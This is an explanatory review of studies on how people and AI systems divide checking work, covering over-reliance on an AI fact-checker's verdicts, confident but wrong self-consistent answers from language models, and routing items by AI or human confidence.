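The fact-checker's output might help people judge the sentences that the AI hands over, but it could also mislead them, since the AI's verdicts on these sentences were wrong 40% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help. Another saw only the AI's web searches and their results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw some mix of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which consisted of one AI-written argument that the sentence was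 accurate and another that it wasn't.

The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings on the 280 sentences. The figure marked as an estimate is calculated from the others in its row.

| What people saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (estimate) |

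Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people a lot when the AI was right and hurt them badly when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean that people did worse with help than without it on the sentences the AI got wrong. With only the quoted evidence, people improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. They had to reach their own conclusions, and the quotations may have been useful even where the AI had misread them.

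The debate produced no over-reliance but didn't help either, with an accuracy of 64.9%. It contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, so people may have ignored it.

Showing the AI's confidence didn't protect people from its mistakes. The confidence shown for these sentences was never above 62%, and the instructions explained that this was roughly the chance that the AI was right. Yet when the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw the verdict and its confidence still did significantly worse than people without help. It is less clear that the confidence figure itself did any harm, because at least one of the conditions in which Jain and colleagues found no over-reliance showed almost as large a drop, which just missed statistical significance.

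A bonus for accurate ratings didn't fix over-reliance either. On sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61% to 67%, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were still much less accurate.

The advantage of evidence over no help could partly be luck (p = 0.023). The researchers tested nine kinds of help. If those tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one difference this large about 19% of the time.

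### Practice removed the benefit

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This was the study's best result and significantly higher than the 89.3% that people reached without help.

But the two groups differed in more than the evidence. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, whereas the group that reached 91.3% could include people from earlier rounds. In a later round, people without help reached a total of 90.3%, even with fewer ratings per sentence, and people with evidence reached 90.5%, which was no real improvement. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may therefore account for a good part of the gain that first seemed to come from the evidence.

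By then, individual ratings made without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Some raters had practised on this and similar tasks, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. People who can find good evidence themselves have less need for the AI's evidence. Showing these more practised raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

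Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adjusting the help they give people as those people improve. The AI confidence threshold must also be adjusted, because the best setting depends on how accurate the people are.

### When an AI agrees with itself and is wrong

Routing by self-consistency works only if the AI disagrees with itself more often when it is wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this on much harder questions. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from three OpenAI models, 265,000 in total. Some questions came from a mathematics competition and others from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

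These are the results for GPQA. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the 50 answers were the same.

| Model | Majority answer wrong, all questions | Questions with high agreement | Majority answer wrong, given high agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

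GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, agreed with itself most often, but its answers were barely more likely to be correct when agreement was high. They were wrong 48% of the time in those cases, compared with 52% overall.

A router lets through every error the AI makes with high confidence. If it leaves a share *k* of the items to the AI, and the AI gets a share *e* of those wrong, then at least *k* × *e* of all final answers will be wrong. For the DeepMind fact-checker, this minimum was about 6.5%. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA with a threshold of 80%, it would be 0.77 × 0.48, or about 37%. The reviewers would recheck 23% of the questions and see only about 29% of the errors, little better than if they chose questions at random.

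Running the model again wouldn't help much. For 28% of the questions that the students gave GPT-4.1, every student who tried the question got a confident wrong answer. Some of the model's consistency also came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across the different orders only 56% of the time.

The DeepMind system may still have been sound despite these results. Its AI could search the web and had only two possible verdicts, and its confidence did track its accuracy on the sentences tested. GPQA is deliberately difficult, and a few of its official answers may be wrong. The OpenAI models are also old, and none was trained to reason before answering. Ding ran a small check on newer Claude models, which do reason first, with 10 answers to each of 48 questions. When agreement was high, Claude Sonnet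 4.6 was wrong 20% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36% of the time. Agreement is therefore more reliable for some models than others, even from the same company, and a threshold tuned for one may not suit another.

Better models may even make the problem relatively larger. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes from two families, counting an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all repeated it. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. If that continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will be undetectable from disagreement between answers.

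A second model could reveal some of these errors. In the same study, a larger model from another family made the same self-consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first model had made one. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong about a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14 (71%), compared with about 38% expected by chance. Multiple-choice questions make such coincidences more likely, since there are only three wrong options. But two models can share a misconception, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right.

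The simplest safeguard is to have people check a small random sample of the items the AI is confident about. This measures the AI's error rate on those items, which would otherwise be unknown.

### Human confidence compared with AI confidence

People in the DeepMind study also rated their own confidence on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues didn't analyse those ratings. So we can't tell from the study whether dividing the work by people's confidence would have worked as well as dividing it by the AI's. Few studies have compared the two directly.

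*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest comparison of two ways of dividing work between people and an AI. People and the AI identified what was in 100 photographs, choosing from ten options each time. In one arrangement, people chose which photographs to pass to the AI. In the other, the AI passed people the photographs it was uncertain about. The combination beat the AI alone only when the AI delegated. The people weren't prejudiced against the AI, and when the researchers taught them to delegate whenever they were unsure, they followed the rule carefully. But they improved only slightly, because they often misjudged which photographs they could identify.

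*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Jain, compared routing questions by an AI's confidence with routing them by both the AI's and people's confidence. The 952 test questions covered subjects such as science, reading and detecting deception by an AI. GPT-5-mini alone got 68.9% right. Routing by its confidence gave 69.2%, and also using people's confidence gave 69.3%. The extra 0.1 of a point is about one question, which is too small a difference to show that human confidence added anything.

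The published Brier scores, where lower is better, allow another rough comparison. After statistical calibration, the AI's confidence scored 0.174, compared with 0.214 if it had always stated its average accuracy. For the human majority, the corresponding scores were 0.222 and 0.250. Using confidence therefore lowered the score by about 19% for the AI and 11% for people. Some of this improvement only reflects knowing that certain sets of questions were harder than others. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

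Routing items to people when the AI is unsure helps only if they are likely to do better than the AI. In this study they rarely did, so routing achieved little. On the questions with the lowest AI confidence, the AI got 37.7% right and the human majority got 35.2%. At DeepMind, people led by 11 points on such items.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up with 3,957 items, found that people could contribute more. People and Claude Sonnet were about equally accurate (62.5% and 65.3%), but on 12.7% of all items people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing whichever was right would have given 78.0% accuracy. The researchers then tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and human or AI partners, some of which used both sides' confidence. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, chosen after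 seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate of the two for every item.

One reason may be that routing changes the final answer only when the person and the AI disagree. An AI can have good resolution overall because it is sure of easy items that everyone gets right, and still be a poor guide to the disputed ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied 24 quiz matches in which expert players teamed up with AI agents, and found that the AI's stated confidence was close to useless when a player and an agent disagreed.

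Systems that combine both signals should also ask people how sure they are before showing them the AI's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) warns that people's self-confidence may drift towards the confidence an AI displays, without any change in their ability. A router would then count the AI's confidence twice.
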